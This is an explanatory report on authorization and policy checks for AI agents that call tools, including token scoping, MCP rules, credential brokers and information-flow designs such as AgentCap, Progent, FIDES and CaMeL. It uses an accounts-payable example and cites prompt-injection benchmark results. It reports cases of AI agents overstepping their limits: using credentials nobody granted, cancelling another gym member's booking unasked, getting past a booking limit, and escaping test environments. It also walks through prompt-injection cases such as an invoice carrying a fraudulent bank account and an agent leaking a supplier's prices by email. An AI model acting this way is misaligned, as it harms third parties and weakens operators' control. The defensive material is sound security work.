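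The last claim guards against token theft, since an ordinary bearer token works for anyone who has a copy. With an OAuth extension called DPoP, the client must also prove with each request that it has a particular private key. Silverlock notes that this proof covers the web address and the type of request but not the body, where a new account number would appear. The harness therefore has to freeze the complete request before checking it and send exactly what it checked.

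### Expiry and revocation

A service that verifies tokens without contacting the issuer may keep accepting a token after the company has revoked it. To prevent this, the service can check each token's number against a list of revoked tokens. The company can also make token lifetimes short enough that it can wait for a stolen token to expire. Someone who steals a ten-minute token at a random moment has five minutes on average to use it, whereas a stolen key with no expiry date works until someone notices the theft and revokes the key.

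Short token lifetimes achieve little if the client can renew its token indefinitely. In Silverlock's design, each renewal is bound by the task's original limits and can't extend the task beyond its maximum duration.

Broad tokens are also harder to revoke in practice. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* notes that revoking a token with maximum privileges disrupts every workflow that relies on it. An administrator who suspects a leak may therefore hesitate to revoke the token. If each task has its own token, she can revoke the one she suspects and interrupt only that task.

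### The rules of the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to other software. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the authorization rules in the July 2026 revision, which build on OAuth.

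The client first calls the tool server without a token. The server refuses the call and should list the OAuth scopes it needs. The client then locates the authorization server, the user consents in a browser, and the client receives a token for that tool server. The tool server must reject tokens meant for any other server. If a later call needs more scopes, the server refuses it and lists the missing ones, and the client can request a token with more scopes, which the protocol calls step-up authorization.

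A tool server often calls another system. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) prohibits the server from forwarding the client's token and requires a separate token for the other system. If the server passed the clerk's token to the finance system, the finance system might treat the request as coming directly from her client, and its log would record the wrong caller.

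These rules leave several gaps for a company to close. Authorization is optional. Tool servers that run on the user's machine and communicate through standard input and output take their credentials from the local environment instead. A server doesn't have to specify which scopes a call requires, and if it doesn't, the client should request every scope that the server advertises. During step-up, the client should request the new scopes together with those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose permissions it needs for other operations. Its authority therefore tends to grow as the session goes on. To limit this growth, Silverlock allows step-up only within the ceiling set at the start of the task.

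### Keeping the secret out of the model's text

A credential broker is a service that obtains or stores credentials so that the model never handles them. Because the credentials are never in the model's context, an injected instruction can't make the model reveal them. The model writes a tool call containing only a supplier number and a proposed account. The harness attaches the token on the way to the finance system and returns the result without the token. Silverlock's broker also binds each token to a key that only the harness holds.

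Models have used credentials nobody gave them, as Anthropic's staff found with Opus 4.6, so a broker needs an environment where the agent can't reach other credentials. NIST says keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. If the agent can open those files, or run commands on the machine where the harness stores its key, it can bypass the broker. Even a hijacked agent that can't reach any credentials can still ask the harness to make any call the token covers.

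### A capability for every call: AgentCap

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, go further and issue a separate capability for each tool call. When the model proposes a call, it also declares an intent from a fixed list. A policy engine outside the model then makes seven checks:

- The agent is not in a sandbox, where it has no authority at all.
- The tool appears in the policy's catalogue.
- Protected arguments, such as a payee, have an acceptable origin.
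- The policy permits the declared intent for this capability.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent already holds valid tokens for any prerequisite steps.
- The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with others from the session.

If the call passes every check, the engine signs a token that names the agent, session, action, resource and intent, with an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. Before forwarding the call, a gateway in front of the tool checks the token again and looks for any revocation. In the banking example, the capability to send money lasts 30 seconds, works once and requires that the agent already hold a token for reading the balance. The model chooses the declared intent, so Suresh and Gao don't treat it as evidence of good faith. The intent only prevents a token issued for one purpose from being used for another.

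An ordinary OAuth scope cannot express the check on origins. The policy's author marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's instructions, and others as untrusted, such as the text of retrieved documents. The engine rejects a protected argument if its value comes only from untrusted text. In the supplier example, this would block a fraudulent bank account in an invoice. It would also block a genuine new account, because a real supplier sends its new details in a document too. A person would have to approve adding the genuine account to the trusted information before the agent could use it.

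The trust score starts at 0.8. Each refused or abnormal call multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal one closes 1% of the gap to 1. The agent loses its write authority after two anomalies and all authority after three. The example capability for sending money requires a score of at least 0.8. Under these defaults, one refused call would lower the score from 0.8 to 0.56 and block new payments until the agent had completed 79 normal calls. An attacker could therefore stop payments by provoking a single refusal, even without being able to steal money.

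Suresh and Gao tested the system on two standard collections of prompt injection attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, with an older model and a newer one. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completed under attack.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks succeeding without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Tasks completed without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
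|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 69.9% |

When there was no attack, AgentCap lowered the completion rate by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points, with the largest drop for GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo, because it refuses calls that lack a prerequisite, combine incompatible rights or contain a protected value with no trusted source. The checks take less than 0.2 milliseconds.

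Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o aimed only to make the model write something, which a gate on tool calls can't prevent. In the others, the gate enforced the policy correctly, but the policy's author had left some arguments unprotected or hadn't marked some fields as untrusted.

The zeros for GPT-5.4 come from one run over 949 attacks and another over 1,054, so the true rates could still be about 0.3%, even if future attacks resemble these. Suresh and Gao did not test attackers who adapt to the system. They also wrote the policies themselves, using the tools' specifications and descriptions of the users' tasks, and froze them before the tests. A company rarely has such a complete list of what its users will ask for. This advantage also affects their comparison with Progent, an earlier system in which the model generates the policy for each task. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, both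 systems let through about the same share of attacks, but without an attack, AgentCap completed 78% of tasks and Progent completed 68%. Part of that difference may be due to people having written AgentCap's policies with care.

### Delegation to sub-agents

If an agent passes part of its work to another agent along with its own token, the sub-agent has the parent's full authority, however small its job. To be safe, each hand-over should only be able to narrow the authority being passed on.

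AgentCap states this rule precisely. Let a parent token have action a, resource r, a remaining number of uses b, an expiry time e and a number d of further hand-overs that it permits. A child token with the corresponding values a′, r′, b′, e′ and d′ is valid only if

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d

Because d falls at every step, no chain can continue indefinitely. Each agent signs the token it hands over, and the gateway checks every token in the chain back to the original, including whether anyone has revoked it, so revoking a token also disables all its descendants. But an agent can't narrow an AgentCap token for a whole supplier record to one of its fields, because the resource must stay the same. Macaroons, an older kind of token, allow such narrowing because any holder can add restrictions, which nobody can then remove.

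For instance, if the accounts-payable agent has a sub-agent read an invoice, the sub-agent's token could grant access to only that file, expire after two minutes, and prohibit further delegation. If hidden text in the invoice took control of the sub-agent, it couldn't file a proposal or open a supplier's record, but it could still return a false account number to the accounts-payable agent.

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined how much of this protection current software provides by default. They work for VotalAI, which sells access control for agents. Their standard is that an agent must be unable to exceed the authority delegated to it, even when an attacker entirely controls its model. From this they derive eight requirements, including a traceable chain back to a human grant, authority that narrows at every step, tokens tied to their holder, quick revocation,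 and decisions made outside the model.

Three popular frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) met none of the eight. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent and found that its out-of-scope tool calls went through. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they read the code instead. None of the three is presented as an authorization system, so the finding is more a warning to developers who assume that protection is built in than a defect in the frameworks.

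Dantuluri and Sundi assessed MCP from its specification and found partial coverage. MCP limits each token to one server, but it has no rule for narrowing authority between agents and no record of an agent-to-agent chain. Some of the more detailed ratings are debatable. They rate MCP twice, once among the frameworks and once among the standards, and the two ratings differ on key rotation, revocation and audit. They also give it full credit for short-lived tokens, which the protocol recommends but doesn't require.

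They then built a broker in about 160 lines of Python. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised sub-agent with a copy of its parent's token could perform all 8,100 actions in the environment, compared with an average of 1.5 when the broker was used. This follows almost directly from the design, since the parent delegated an average of 1.5 actions. The attacks on the broker itself are more informative. It withstood 11 attempts to forge, widen or reuse tokens and accepted none of 200,000 random or altered ones. A stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity, so the protection depends on how well the company secures those identities.

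### Where the standards stand

Dantuluri and Sundi conclude that the individual parts are mature but that no standard yet combines them for agents that delegate to other agents. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual proposal from April, that the `act` claim exists but OAuth's token formats have no consistent way of using it to represent an agent acting for a person. As a result, two systems could both follow the standards and still identify different parties as the actor.

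NIST began work on the problem in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project that would use commercial products to show how companies can apply existing standards to agents. Candidate standards include MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE. The project would start with agents inside an enterprise and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The paper consists largely of questions, such as how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how to tie its identity to that of the human who authorised it.

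The comment period closed on April 2. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since published a summary of them and now takes comments on a rolling basis, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI"). In the programme for a conference session on November 10, Galluzzo still described the demonstration project as planned. The August post advises companies not to wait, because existing standards already allow short-lived, tightly scoped tokens that work at only one service.

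Booth and colleagues also ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose "required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". If the company issues a narrow token at the start, the agent may have to stop halfway through legitimate work, but a broader token may give it rights it never needs.

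## Checking each tool call outside the model

A company that can't predict what its agent will need can issue a token somewhat broader than the task and run a policy check on each call the agent makes with it.

### The path of one call

Suppose the accounts-payable agent reads an invoice from supplier S-204 with a new bank account printed on it. To propose that account, the agent's model requests the tool `propose_account` with two arguments, the supplier and the account number.

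The harness first puts the arguments into a standard form. The model may have written "s-204" in lower case, or split the account number into groups of four. If the policy check and the finance system interpret such a value differently, the check may approve one action and the system carry out another. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, tested his own policy checker, ScopeGate, with 48 disguised or malformed calls, some containing invisible characters or letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. The final version let none through, but an earlier version had accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a value that computers use for undefined results. Checking whether that value exceeds a ceiling always returns false, so the payment passed. The corrected code accepts only a finite number between zero and the ceiling.

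ScopeGate next checks the call against the operator's policy. The policy must list the tool, restricted arguments must have permitted values, any amount must be within its ceiling, and the call must carry an identifier that guards against repeating the same action. ScopeGate refuses any call that fails one of these tests or causes an error in the checker. Other systems can allow a call, refuse it, or ask a person.

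The harness attaches the credential only after a call passes the check, so a call that bypasses the check reaches the finance system with no proof of permission.

The finance system verifies the credential and applies its own rules, using facts that only it holds. It should make this last check as part of the write. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports a database test in which authorisation was a separate step before the write. In that test, 9.1% of all decisions ended in an unsafe write because someone had revoked the authority between the two steps.

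Finally, the software logs each decision, including refusals. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve fields for each event, including the time, the actor, the object, the source of the data, the approval relied on, and the state before and after. The harness has all of this at the time of the call, but an investigator may not be able to reconstruct it later.

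### Offering a tool is not authorising a call

Dantuluri and Sundi found that popular agent frameworks don't enforce delegated authority by themselves. Mellafe Zuvic reached a similar conclusion after reading the public code of LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payments service. By default, all three control which tools an agent can use, which he calls capability gating. None of the three checks the values in a call against a policy before running it. A type check can reject an account number in the wrong format, but it will accept a correctly formatted number that belongs to a thief.

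Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap by giving LangChain a fixed model output with a tool call to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain ran the call, acting as a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. ScopeGate blocked the same call because the account was not on the operator's list.

This demonstration shows what happens to a bad call but doesn't measure how often models make one. For that, Mellafe Zuvic cites a companion test of 27 models, in which injected text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The twelve cheaper models attempted the action 60.3% of the time on average and the fifteen flagship models 18.9%, with wide variation in both groups. Cost gives a company that processes thousands of invoices a reason to choose a cheaper model.

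The audit covers only public code, and Stripe's own servers may apply further checks that it did not examine. Developers can also add a check to any of these frameworks. Stripe's toolkit works with restricted keys, which limit the kinds of operation available but not the amount or recipient of a particular payment.

### Progent's rules

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, designed a language for such policies. Each rule has an effect (allow or forbid), a tool, conditions on the tool's arguments, and a fallback for blocked calls. Adapted to the task of checking S-204's invoice, a policy could look like this:

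```
allow  read_supplier    when { supplier == "S-204" }
allow  propose_account  when { supplier == "S-204" }
forbid write_account    when { true },
       fallback: request user inspection
```

When the model proposes a call, Progent collects the rules for that tool and checks the forbid rules before the allow rules. The first rule whose conditions hold determines whether the call is allowed. If no rule's conditions hold, Progent blocks the call. An injected instruction to propose a new account for supplier S-311 would fail because no rule allows that call.

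Progent already blocks unlisted calls, but the third rule adds a fallback that brings in a person, and it takes precedence over any allow rule that someone later adds for the same tool. The other fallbacks end the run or return a message. By default, Progent sends the agent the reason for the block and an instruction to continue the user's task by other means.

Conditions can compare numbers, test whether a value is on a list, or match a text pattern, but they can't verify that an account really belongs to S-204.

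### Letting a model write the policy

These rules fit a single task, and an office may give its agent hundreds of different tasks. Progent therefore has a language model write the policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before any outside text reaches the model.

Sometimes nobody can know which tools the agent will need until it has started work, for example when the user asks it to do whatever Alice's email says. Progent lets the model revise the policy as tool results arrive, but those results may contain injected text. The model first decides, without seeing the latest result, whether the policy needs an update. If it does, the model then uses the result to draft one.

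A solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, compares the draft with the current policy. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A revised policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The solver searches for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If it finds one, the update is an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes other permissions. For example, restricting a rule from all suppliers to S-204 goes through automatically, but then adding S-311 needs approval. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of updates were expansions.

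With GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence, 2.5% with the initial policy alone, and 1.0% with policy updates. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the ASB attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones.

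Shi and colleagues measured the 1.0% while automatically approving every policy expansion, to simulate a careless user. In that setting the solver's result doesn't affect what the agent can do, so the figure measures how well GPT-4o writes policies. The formal guarantee that an agent's permissions can't grow without approval matters only if someone is willing to refuse. When people reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

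These results are from 2025, on models that newer ones have since surpassed. They also depend on the set-up. In Suresh and Gao's later comparison, roughly 5% of attacks got past Progent. Newer agents are less vulnerable even without Progent, but they still benefit from it. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% of the time with it.

### FAVA: a model reads, a solver decides

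Many written limits depend on what has already happened. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied the instruction files that software projects provide for coding agents and found that 90% of the projects had rules about order, such as running the tests before submitting code. A Progent rule that checks only the arguments of the current call can't express a required order.

FAVA uses a language model to interpret the instructions and a solver to decide whether an action is allowed. The model reads the task and its rules and fills in a structured form with the intent, the assets to protect, the actions, the obligations and the destinations of any data. It links each entry to the passage that supports it. Ordinary code converts the form into a graph of steps and their dependencies, which grows as the agent works. The solver checks each action that has an effect against the graph before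 the agent takes it.

In the supplier example, the company could require a recorded approval before any write. In FAVA's notation, with A[v, write] meaning that step v has permission to write, the rule would be

A[v, write] ⇒ Seen(approved, v)

Seen(approved, v) is true only if an approval appears in the record before step v. If granting the permission would break a rule, the solver returns the violation and a gateway blocks the action without human review. The gateway does the same when the solver finds no violation but the model has marked the task as sensitive or ambiguous.

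Zhang and colleagues tested FAVA on 801 cases from four sets. The last column of the table shows how a system that blocked everything would have scored, calculated from their counts.

| Test set | Violations blocked | Harmless cases allowed | Correct decisions | Score for blocking everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoBench | 196 of 201 | 1 of 16 | 90.8% | 92.6% |
| OpenAgentSafety | 301 of 303 | 2 of 56 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
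| ActPlane, public cases | 20 of 20 | 15 of 15 | 100% | 57.1% |
| ActPlane, recorded runs | 114 of 114 | 76 of 76 | 100% | 60.0% |

Overall, FAVA stopped 98.9% of violations and made the right decision in 90.5% of cases. But on OctoBench and OpenAgentSafety, where the model had to work from natural-language tasks, it allowed only 3 of 72 harmless cases. Blocking everything would have scored as well or better there. The perfect score on recorded runs is weak evidence of how well the model interprets what it reads, because the benchmark's own labels identified the violating steps. FAVA's results are therefore good evidence that a solver can enforce a well-specified policy, but not that a model can yet extract one from ordinary instructions.

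The errors came from the extraction. In one harmless request, a user wanted an apology that quoted an offensive remark, and FAVA treated the quotation as new abuse. In another case, the model missed a project's testing and export requirements, so the solver had no rule to apply and permitted the action. Speed is less of a problem, since the initial reading took 18.9 seconds on average and each later check had a median time under a millisecond.

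### Who should write the policy

A check can enforce a policy correctly even when the policy itself is wrong. A model can write a rule so broad that it allows an attack, or so narrow that it blocks legitimate work. The solver can't detect either error because it has no independent record of what the user wanted.

Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of a policy, even one prepared in advance, come from a model's output, because whatever corrupts the call could also corrupt the rule. Progent and FAVA do not meet this requirement. However, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on policies being correct and complete, and that writing them by hand is error-prone. It also warns that injected text could lead the update step to loosen a policy.

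The choice partly depends on the task. An operator can list a merchant's verified payout accounts in advance, but can't anticipate every request in Alice's email.

Progent checks an organisation's fixed general rules before the rules that the model wrote for the task. If a general rule forbids a call, the model's rules can't allow it. A general rule that allows a call also prevents the model from narrowing that permission for a particular task, so the organisation would do best to use general rules mainly for prohibitions.

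The company itself could forbid the accounts-payable agent from approving anything and from making any write that lacks approval. A model could then choose which supplier's record each task concerns. If the model chose wrongly, the agent might file a bad proposal or get stuck, but it couldn't redirect a payment.

### Why the service has to check too

Andrew Bird, an Australian software developer, used an OpenClaw agent to book gym classes. When he was fourth on a waiting list, he asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent cancelled the first person's place on the list without being told to, which moved Bird to third. According to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, Bird asked the agent to undo this, and it reported that it couldn't restore the other member's place.

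The security company Aikido built an imitation of the booking system and ran Claude Opus 4.6 on it through OpenClaw ten times. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) reports that the agent got past a one-week booking limit in nine runs, and that in five of those it did so after the user's first message. The website enforced this limit, but the server behind it did not. The server also did not check that users owned the reservations they cancelled, and the agent exploited this in two runs. The nine-in-ten rate may not carry over to other settings, because Aikido tested only one version of OpenClaw on one invented application. Aikido also switched off the model's reasoning, and expected more refusals with it on.

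A policy check in front of the agent would probably have missed the cancellations. A rule can allow or forbid cancelling in general, but the reservation number in the call doesn't show whose reservation it is. The server holds that information. It also receives requests from people and scripts that don't go through the agent's software, and the missing ownership check exposes it to all of them.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured what happens when a service does check scope. Hagverdiyev had the model read the injected text and produce one request, then replayed that same request under different credentials, resetting the service each time. Reusing the request separates the effect of the credentials from chance, since an attacked model may behave differently on each run. The test used five small models and 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments.

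With a broad token, the service carried out a harmful request in 8.9% to 37.8% of valid decisions made under attack, depending on the model. With tokens scoped to the task, it carried out no harmful requests and refused none of the 2,463 permitted ones. These zeros mainly confirm that the software enforced its lists of permitted actions, because Hagverdiyev wrote the list for each scenario and counted a request as harmful only if it fell outside the list and ran.

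The models chose an out-of-scope action 2,054 times, and 1,649 of these actions succeeded with the broad token. The other 405 failed even with the broad token, so a less careful comparison might have credited the narrow token with stopping them. After a refusal, Qwen3 4B always continued safely, meaning that its next action was permitted or it stopped calling tools. Mistral 7B did so in only about 54% of cases, with invalid replies counted as failures. This measure does not show whether the models finished the task.

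Hagverdiyev also ran a small test on six AgentDojo tasks, using that benchmark's own scoring. Attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and 0 of 24 with narrow ones. The agent completed 5 of its tasks with broad permissions and 6 with narrow ones, but the test was too small to show how much narrow permissions reduce the work an agent can complete.

### The cost of wrong refusals

Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through five general rules. Each rule requires prior approval for one type of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or configuration. On AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%). They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%), with a 95% confidence interval of 22.0% to 37.8%.

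At those rates, most alarms would be false wherever attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand contained a successful attack, about one alarm in 420 would be genuine. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking calls. The replay also can't show how much work blocking would have prevented, since a live agent might have found a permitted way to finish.

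The rules did badly partly because the user in the AgentDojo recordings sends only one message, at the start, so no one can approve anything the agent proposes. Every rule therefore only checks whether an action is of a risky type. In the banking tasks, where moving money is the normal work, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs.

A company that records approvals should see fewer false alarms. In τ-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service conversations, the policy requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before making a change. Kekatos and colleagues found explicit prior permission in 52.5% of its runs.

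More specific rules also reduce false alarms. A rule against any unapproved transfer flagged 44.0% of harmless banking runs. Limiting the rule to payees who had not appeared in earlier account data lowered that to 24.0%, but it also lowered detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. The drop in false alarms amounts to only five of the 25 harmless runs, but the pattern held across the other models in the collection.

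Attackers could exploit this refinement by planting one line formatted like an account entry. In testing, that line made the attacker's account appear familiar in 94% of the transfers that the rule would have flagged. A revised rule treated a payee as familiar only if the name came back in response to a lookup that the agent had actually made. The planted line stopped working, and the rule flagged exactly as many attacks and harmless runs as before. An attacker who controls the system that answers the lookup could still defeat the revised rule.

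For the accounts-payable agent, a rule about familiar payees would have the same drawback as AgentCap's check on origins, since it would flag every genuine change of bank account. The check should send the calls it flags to a reviewer instead of refusing them.

### Every route has to pass through the check

These checks work only if the agent cannot produce the effect without passing through them. The gym's booking limit failed because it applied to the website but not to direct requests. Zhang and colleagues state this condition as an assumption behind FAVA's guarantee.

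It is easy to leave gaps in these checks by accident. Progent can run as a proxy between an agent and its external tools, which requires no change to the agent's code. In that mode, it doesn't check calls to tools built into the agent. If one of those tools can run commands on a computer, the agent may be able to contact the finance system directly. Less obviously, if the finance system imports a spreadsheet every night, an agent with permission to edit that spreadsheet could change a supplier's account without calling the tool that the policy protects.

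In 2026, agents escaped test environments and reached outside systems, as OpenAI acknowledged in one case. A company therefore shouldn't assume that an agent will use only the routes its designers intended.

The company can configure its network so that only the gateway can reach the finance system. It can also have the finance system reject any request without a credential that the gateway attaches, which blocks even routes nobody has thought of, provided that the agent can't find another valid credential. To test these controls, an engineer can send a harmless request to the finance system from the agent's own environment, without going through the gateway. If the request succeeds, the agent can bypass the policy check.

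## When every step is permitted but the result is not

Even if every call goes through a policy check, permitted calls can add up to something the company would have forbidden. An agent allowed to read a confidential record and send email can email the record to an outsider. Both calls pass because the policy check evaluates each one separately.

### Two permitted calls and a leak

Suppose a clerk asks the agent to compare what suppliers S-204 and S-311 charge for the same part, then to ask S-311 for a better offer. Even a token limited to exactly this task must let the agent read both suppliers' records and email S-311. If the email mentions S-204's price, the company has disclosed S-204's terms to a competitor. The agent might include the price because of an instruction hidden in S-311's price list, or to help it negotiate.

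A rule on the email's arguments can confirm the recipient, but the body is free text, so a filter that searches for S-204's price would miss "about 8% below yours". *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) makes authorisation depend on the combination of the piece of data, its source, the purpose of the operation, the recipient, and the field that carries the data.

A message can expose confidential text without containing it. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise a project's configuration in an online document and email the link to the operations team. The agent copies passwords or keys from the configuration into the document, then sends an email that contains only the link.

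The bluntest remedy is to take away the sending tool once the agent has read something untrusted. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives a computer-checked proof that this works for agents that follow a plan fixed in advance, provided that each injected instruction triggers a single call and the tool is never restored. If the agent keeps the tool until it has read an untrusted email and then a secret, an injected call can send the secret before the tool is removed. Removing the tool also prevents the agent from answering the email it has just read. Dongol's standard compares the agent with one that ignores injected text, so it accepts any disclosure that the plan itself contains.

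### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along as the agent works. FIDES, a Microsoft design that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, uses two kinds. A confidentiality label lists who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted. If the agent produces z from x and y, then

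readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

and z is untrusted if either input was. A message may go out only if every recipient is among its readers. A consequential action, such as a payment, may run only if the decision to take it came from trusted data.

In the example, S-204 and S-311 may each read their own price, and the company's staff may read both. Only the staff may read a text that draws on both prices, so the system blocks the email to S-311 however the agent words it.

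The company has to apply the reader rule even when no untrusted text is involved. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) allows some messages to be sent if they satisfy either rule, since a disclosure decided on trusted data alone is presumably intentional. That would prevent a disclosure caused by the hidden instruction in the price list, but not one caused by the agent's own clumsy negotiating.

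Labels also spread too far. Nobody can tell reliably which parts of its input a model used, so the safe course is to label its output with the combined labels of everything it has read. Under this rule, after reading S-204's record, the agent couldn't even send S-311 a polite request for a discount. In the extreme case, every piece of data carries every label, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion. Costa and colleagues tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo and found that adding label checks to an ordinary agent cut the share of tasks it completed from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% in the Slack messaging program.

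FIDES reduces this loss by hiding restricted results from the main model. It stores each result in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to another tool. If the main model needs information from the contents, a second model without tools can provide it, and that model's output can be restricted to yes or no. With checks on, FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks and 47.6% of the Slack tasks. No real attack succeeded, whereas 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks.

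These labels follow data that the agent copies or transforms, but they don't cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent asks S-311 for a better offer only when S-204 is cheaper, S-311 can infer from the request that S-204's price is lower.

### CaMeL: the plan comes first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, separates planning from reading altogether. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describe its parts, which work as follows:

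1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program before it sees any outside data.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When a step involves reading untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model that can't call tools. The answer goes into a variable that the planning model never sees.
4. Each value carries a label with its sources and permitted readers, and the interpreter checks the labels against a policy before it makes a call.

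For an invoice from S-204, the plan might be:

```
invoice = read_invoice("INV-1009")
account = quarantined_model("Which account is printed here?", invoice)
record  = read_supplier("S-204")
if account != record.account:
    propose_account("S-204", account)
```

A hidden instruction in the invoice to email the supplier list has no effect, because the program has no such step and the invoice can't add one. But the invoice can still supply a false account number, and data can affect which permitted branch the program takes.

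The design works best when the user's request determines the steps. It can't carry out a request such as "do whatever Alice's email says", because the planner never reads the email. Kolluri and colleagues report that defences of this kind lowered task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30% in the 2025 evaluations of CaMeL and FIDES.

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) reran CaMeL with newer models on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks and compared it with their own system, ELBA. In ELBA, the agent writes short programs as it goes, and the software rejects any program that could break the rules. The table shows how many tasks each system completed when there was no attack.

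| Model | CaMeL, no data policies | CaMeL, with policies | ELBA, no policies | ELBA, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Slack tasks are hard for CaMeL because the right steps often depend on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues found this in 43% of the Slack tasks, but in only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks. CaMeL should be better suited to checking invoices, which takes much the same steps each time.

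Both systems resisted every attack with or without data policies, so the benchmark's attacks no longer show what the policies add. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worst case in ELBA by making the model that reads untrusted data carry out the attacker's instructions. Without policies, between 16% and 42% of injections succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none of the 735 injections per model succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 67–76% to 40–48%.

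When a call is blocked, the system can ask a person instead of failing the task. Kolluri and colleagues argue that FIDES is therefore fairly compared with an agent that asks before every consequential action, as many products do. With OpenAI's o3-mini, such an agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without asking anyone. FIDES completed 50.1%, and a version that told the model about the labels and policies so that it could plan around them completed 59.1%.

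### Which text may choose which field

An invoice is untrusted, yet a new account number has to come from somewhere. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, asks a more specific question than whether the text is trustworthy: did it have the authority to choose this particular field of this particular action? In a proposal to change S-204's account, the answers might be:

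| Field | What may choose it | What the invoice may contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The clerk's request and the company's policy | Nothing |
| Supplier | The clerk's request | Nothing |
| New account | A validated number from the invoice | The number |
| Approval | The finance system's record of a reviewer's decision | Nothing, even if it contains the word "approved" |
| Comment | Any text, kept as data | A quotation |

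Trusted code lets the account number through by checking it and issuing a typed release valid only for that field. Another agent that later reads the quotation in the comment must treat it as untrusted again.

The system, CXI, tracks both the source of the text and what influenced each choice. If a tool's name is on the company's own list but the model picked it because of instructions in the invoice, CXI attributes the choice to the invoice. CXI also checks whether the call is allowed, and each authorised call uses up a one-time capability, so the invoice can't trigger a repeat. For content that the receiving system will interpret, such as a code change, CXI authorises the exact effect. A digest of the whole action links these checks, and any later change invalidates them.

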